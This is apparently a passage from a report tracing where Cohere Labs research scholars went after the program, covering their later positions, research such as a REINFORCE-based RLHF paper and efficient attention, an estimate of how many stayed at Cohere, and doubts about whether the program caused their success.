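The table groups people by their latest known position. It includes Ted Zadouri, who may have been a 2023 scholar, but leaves out the other three possible scholars, Meriem Boubdir, David Mora and Oliver Bolton, because nothing is known of their later careers.

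| Scholar | Cohort | Next position | Latest known position | Source date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At Cohere** | | | | |
| Ahmadian | Probably 2023 | Researcher, Cohere | Same | Undated, 2024 or later |
| Aryabumi | 2024 | Member of technical staff, Cohere | Same | Late 2025 |
| Nan | Started July 2024 | Member of technical staff, Cohere | Same | Late 2025 |
| **Doctoral study** | | | | |
| Pozzobon | Probably 2023 | Doctoral student, University of Washington | Same | June 2026 |
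| Shimabucoro | 2024 | Research intern, Cohere | Incoming doctoral student, Stanford | December 2025 |
| **University, status unconfirmed** | | | | |
| Zadouri | Possibly 2023 | Unknown | Princeton computer science department | May 2025 |
| **Unknown** | | | | |
| Marion | 2023 | Unknown | Research Scholar | October 2023 |
| Dang | 2024 | Unknown | Research Scholar | November 2024 |
| Aakanksha, Gritsch, Kaddar, Odumakinde | 2024 | Unknown | Research Scholar | May 2024 |
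| Abagyan | 2025 | Unknown | Research Scholar | Late 2025 |
| Gureja | 2025 | Unknown | Research Scholar | July 2025 |
| Khairi | 2025 | Unknown | Research Scholar | Mid-2025 |

"Next position" means the first one on record after the program, so some people may have done something else in between. Aryabumi's cohort, for example, was due to finish in August 2024, but the conference page that gives the new job title dates from about a year later. Nobody in the table has a confirmed job at another company, and only Pozzobon has a confirmed position in 2026.

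### From the lab to the company

The best-documented move into Cohere is Ahmadian's, because he described it himself. He said on TalkRL that he had been a research scholar at the lab and now did research mostly at Cohere itself. The interview is undated, but Cohere's staff page still listed him as a scholar in May 2024, so either he recorded the interview after that or the page was out of date.

Ahmadian's earlier work was on making models cheaper to run. During the scholarship he came across reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. A separate reward model, trained on people's choices, scores each answer, and the developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ahmadian had read OpenAI papers that used an algorithm called PPO for this last step and could not see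 why it was the right tool.

PPO comes from fields such as game-playing, where a program starts out acting at random and its training signal is very noisy. It reduces the noise with a second network that predicts how well an unfinished attempt will turn out, but errors in those predictions bias the training. Ahmadian's team argued that a language model doesn't need this trade-off because it is already competent when RLHF begins. They went back to REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm, and to a variant that generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the others:

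adjusted score of answer i = Rᵢ − average reward of the other answers

Here Rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 2, 3, 4 and 7. The best answer's adjusted score is +4, because the other three rewards average 3, and training makes that answer more likely. The worst answer's adjusted score is about −2.7, so it becomes less likely. Computing these scores doesn't require a second network.

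Ahmadian expected REINFORCE to beat PPO, but the size of the difference surprised him. He said that scoring only the finished answer would probably work less well in mathematics or programming, where a developer can reward individual steps.

He called the resulting paper, *Back to Basics*, an "artifact of that scholarship". When asked whether it could affect how Cohere trains its own models, he said "for sure". Alice Schoenauer Sebag, who works on AI safety at Cohere, includes the company's 2025 report on its Command A model in her online publication list, with Ahmadian among the authors. This is consistent with him staying into 2025, but the credit could also reflect work he did before leaving.

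Aryabumi and Nan also seem to have moved from the lab to the wider company. In its list of speakers at the Connect 2025 conference, Cohere Labs described both as members of technical staff at Cohere, the company's title for regular research and engineering employees, but listed several other speakers under Cohere Labs. Both were still presenting research they had done with the lab.

### Doctoral study

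Luiza Pozzobon's personal website confirms the scholar title, which previously appeared only on Cohere's staff page. Pozzobon completed a master's at the University of Campinas, then moved to the University of Washington for a doctorate supervised by Noah Smith and Luke Zettlemoyer. The site doesn't say when the doctorate began. The master's may have overlapped with the work at Cohere, since Pozzobon listed both affiliations in March 2024.

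As a scholar, Pozzobon measured and reduced toxic output, but the questions now on the website are about information theory, such as how a model compresses information into its weights and how much someone with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. Of the earlier work, Max Marion's study of which training text to discard, which Pozzobon co-wrote, is probably the closest to these interests. The site's three selected publications all date from 2023 and came out of the lab.

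Shimabucoro's move was more gradual. By her own account, she began a research internship at Cohere in the second half of 2024, with little or no gap after the program. Ahmet Üstün and Sebastian Ruder, who had been one of her four mentors as a scholar, supervised the internship. During those months, the EMNLP conference accepted her scholar project for an oral presentation. In 2025 she co-wrote *Kaleidoscope*, a set of multilingual exams for testing models that handle images.

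She was still an undergraduate at the University of São Paulo when she wrote that she was an incoming doctoral student at Stanford. That description was still on the site in December 2025, but the site's newest entry was from the first half of the year, so she may already have started by December.

No source confirms that Zadouri held the scholarship or went on to doctoral study, but *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) lists Zadouri in Princeton's computer science department.

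The Princeton paper deals with a memory problem, as Zadouri's Cohere project did. A language model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier piece of text, and it has to fetch them again to write each new piece. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 295 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but standard attention (the part of the model that uses the keys and values) does only about one, so much of the chip sits idle.

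Zadouri and colleagues designed one version in which a single stored set serves as the values and as half of each key. It needed roughly half the storage of a common method that already shares keys and values. In a 1.47-billion-parameter model, it also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 10.12 compared with 10.20 (lower is better).

Tri Dao, who leads a research group at Princeton, lists Zadouri as a joint first author, with two others, on *FlashAttention-4*, a 2026 conference paper about running attention efficiently on newer chips. So their collaboration lasted, but a shared paper does not show what position Zadouri holds.

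### Scholars whose next step is unknown

Marion kept working on the same subject after leaving. *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024) cites a May 2024 paper, co-written by Marion, on using small models to decide which training text to discard. The citation doesn't list an employer, and no résumé from after April 2023 has turned up. In the résumé posted that month, Marion (2023) gives January 2023 as the start of the scholarship, so Marion finished in October because of a longer stay, not a late start.

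John Dang also stayed longer than planned. The cohort was due to finish in August 2024, but Dang still used the title Research Scholar that November.

Aakanksha co-wrote papers with people at Cohere in 2025 and 2026, and so may have stayed there. But co-authors often finish a project after one of them has left, so Aakanksha remains in the unknown group.

The 2026 cohort, whose members have not yet been identified, is missing. Cohere scheduled that program to end in late August, so any scholars who finished on time have had only about three months to start something new.

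### Work on AI safety

No alumnus is known to hold a job devoted to AI safety. Several have worked on related problems, mostly while they were scholars. Aakanksha's main project was about reducing harmful output across languages and cultures, and Pozzobon's about toxic text. Dang described a research focus on alignment, the effort to make models act in line with human values, and asked where current methods fall short.

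*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), listed among Schoenauer Sebag's publications, has 16 authors, including Dang, Aryabumi and Aakanksha. All three had joined the lab as 2024 scholars, and the paper came out about nine months after their cohort's planned end. It is the clearest sign that scholars continued safety research after the program, although one paper does not show that safety became anyone's main job.

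Ahmadian's work is harder to classify. Developers use RLHF to make models safer as well as more helpful, but his paper is about doing it efficiently. Pozzobon mentions an interest in "(mechanistic?) interpretability" (question mark in the original), the study of a model's inner workings. Many safety researchers pursue it, but the website does not present the work as safety research.

### How many scholars stayed at Cohere

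Four of the five traced scholars took a job or internship at Cohere, but the share among all scholars may be lower. The evidence for Aryabumi and Nan comes from Cohere's own conference page, and an engineer who left for a company that doesn't publish staff lists would be much harder to find.

Cohere Labs counted 21 scholars in the first three cohorts. Five have been traced, and four of those stayed at Cohere. The true share who stayed is therefore between 19% (4 of 21), if none of the 16 untraced scholars stayed, and 95% (20 of 21), if all of them did.

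Changing the doubtful cases makes little difference:

| Assumption | k | m | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and internships both count | 5 | 4 | 19–95% |
| Shimabucoro's internship does not count | 5 | 3 | 14–90% |
| Cohere did not include Nan in the 21 | 4 | 3 | 14–95% |
| Zadouri was a scholar and did not stay | 6 | 4 | 19–90% |

The logos could narrow the range slightly. If Mosaic Research and Nvidia each hired a different untraced scholar straight from the program, at most 18 of the 21 (86%) stayed. But either scholar could have worked at Cohere first.

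Each newly traced scholar would narrow the range by about five percentage points, and tracing 12 more would bring it below 20 points. Cohere presumably already knows where most of the scholars went, at least those it hired, and could publish a total without naming anyone.

### Whether the program opens careers

Cohere Labs says it set up the program to "help close the gap between research experience and opportunity". Some scholars clearly did well afterward, but there are good reasons to doubt that the program was the cause.

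Several scholars were strong candidates before they started. Shimabucoro had a workshop paper, Dang and Nan had master's degrees, and Marion had worked as a machine-learning engineer for four years. They might have reached a good doctoral program or AI company anyway, perhaps a year later. The selection process is meant to find promising people, so even a program that taught them nothing would have successful alumni.

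Successful scholars are also easier to trace. Doctoral students tend to have websites, and researchers at AI companies put their names on papers, but someone who quit research after eight months may have left no public sign of it. The nine untraced scholars could have done just as well as the five known ones, but those five can't be treated as typical.

There is no comparison of scholars' careers with those of rejected applicants. Andreas Stöffelbauer, the rejected 2026 applicant, had already worked at Microsoft and Skyscanner, so rejection need not mean a stalled career. But his is a single case, and his later career would not show what the program would have done for him.

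Even so, the program probably helped some of them. It gave Marion a first paper, as lead author. Pozzobon's list of selected publications would be much shorter without it. Research papers are among the main things doctoral admissions committees look at, and few people can produce papers like these without an employer's computing resources.

References are a plausible second benefit, since scholars spend months working with established researchers whose opinions are respected elsewhere. No scholar has said publicly who wrote their recommendation letters. Shimabucoro's internship is the closest to direct evidence, because a mentor who already knew her work supervised her there.

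Ahmadian's account is the best evidence that the program affected a scholar's career. He said he was introduced to preference training at the lab, and it then became his main subject as a researcher at Cohere. Talent alone could explain why a company hired him, but not why he worked on that subject. He might still have discovered it elsewhere, since RLHF was attracting a lot of attention at the time. The direct hires also had an advantage over outside applicants, because Cohere had seen them work for months before deciding whether to hire them.

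A fair test of the program's effect on careers would compare scholars with applicants who narrowly missed a place, perhaps two years later, and would need Cohere's records of who reached the final round. With 21 people in each group, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points in the share working in research, for example, could easily be due to chance.
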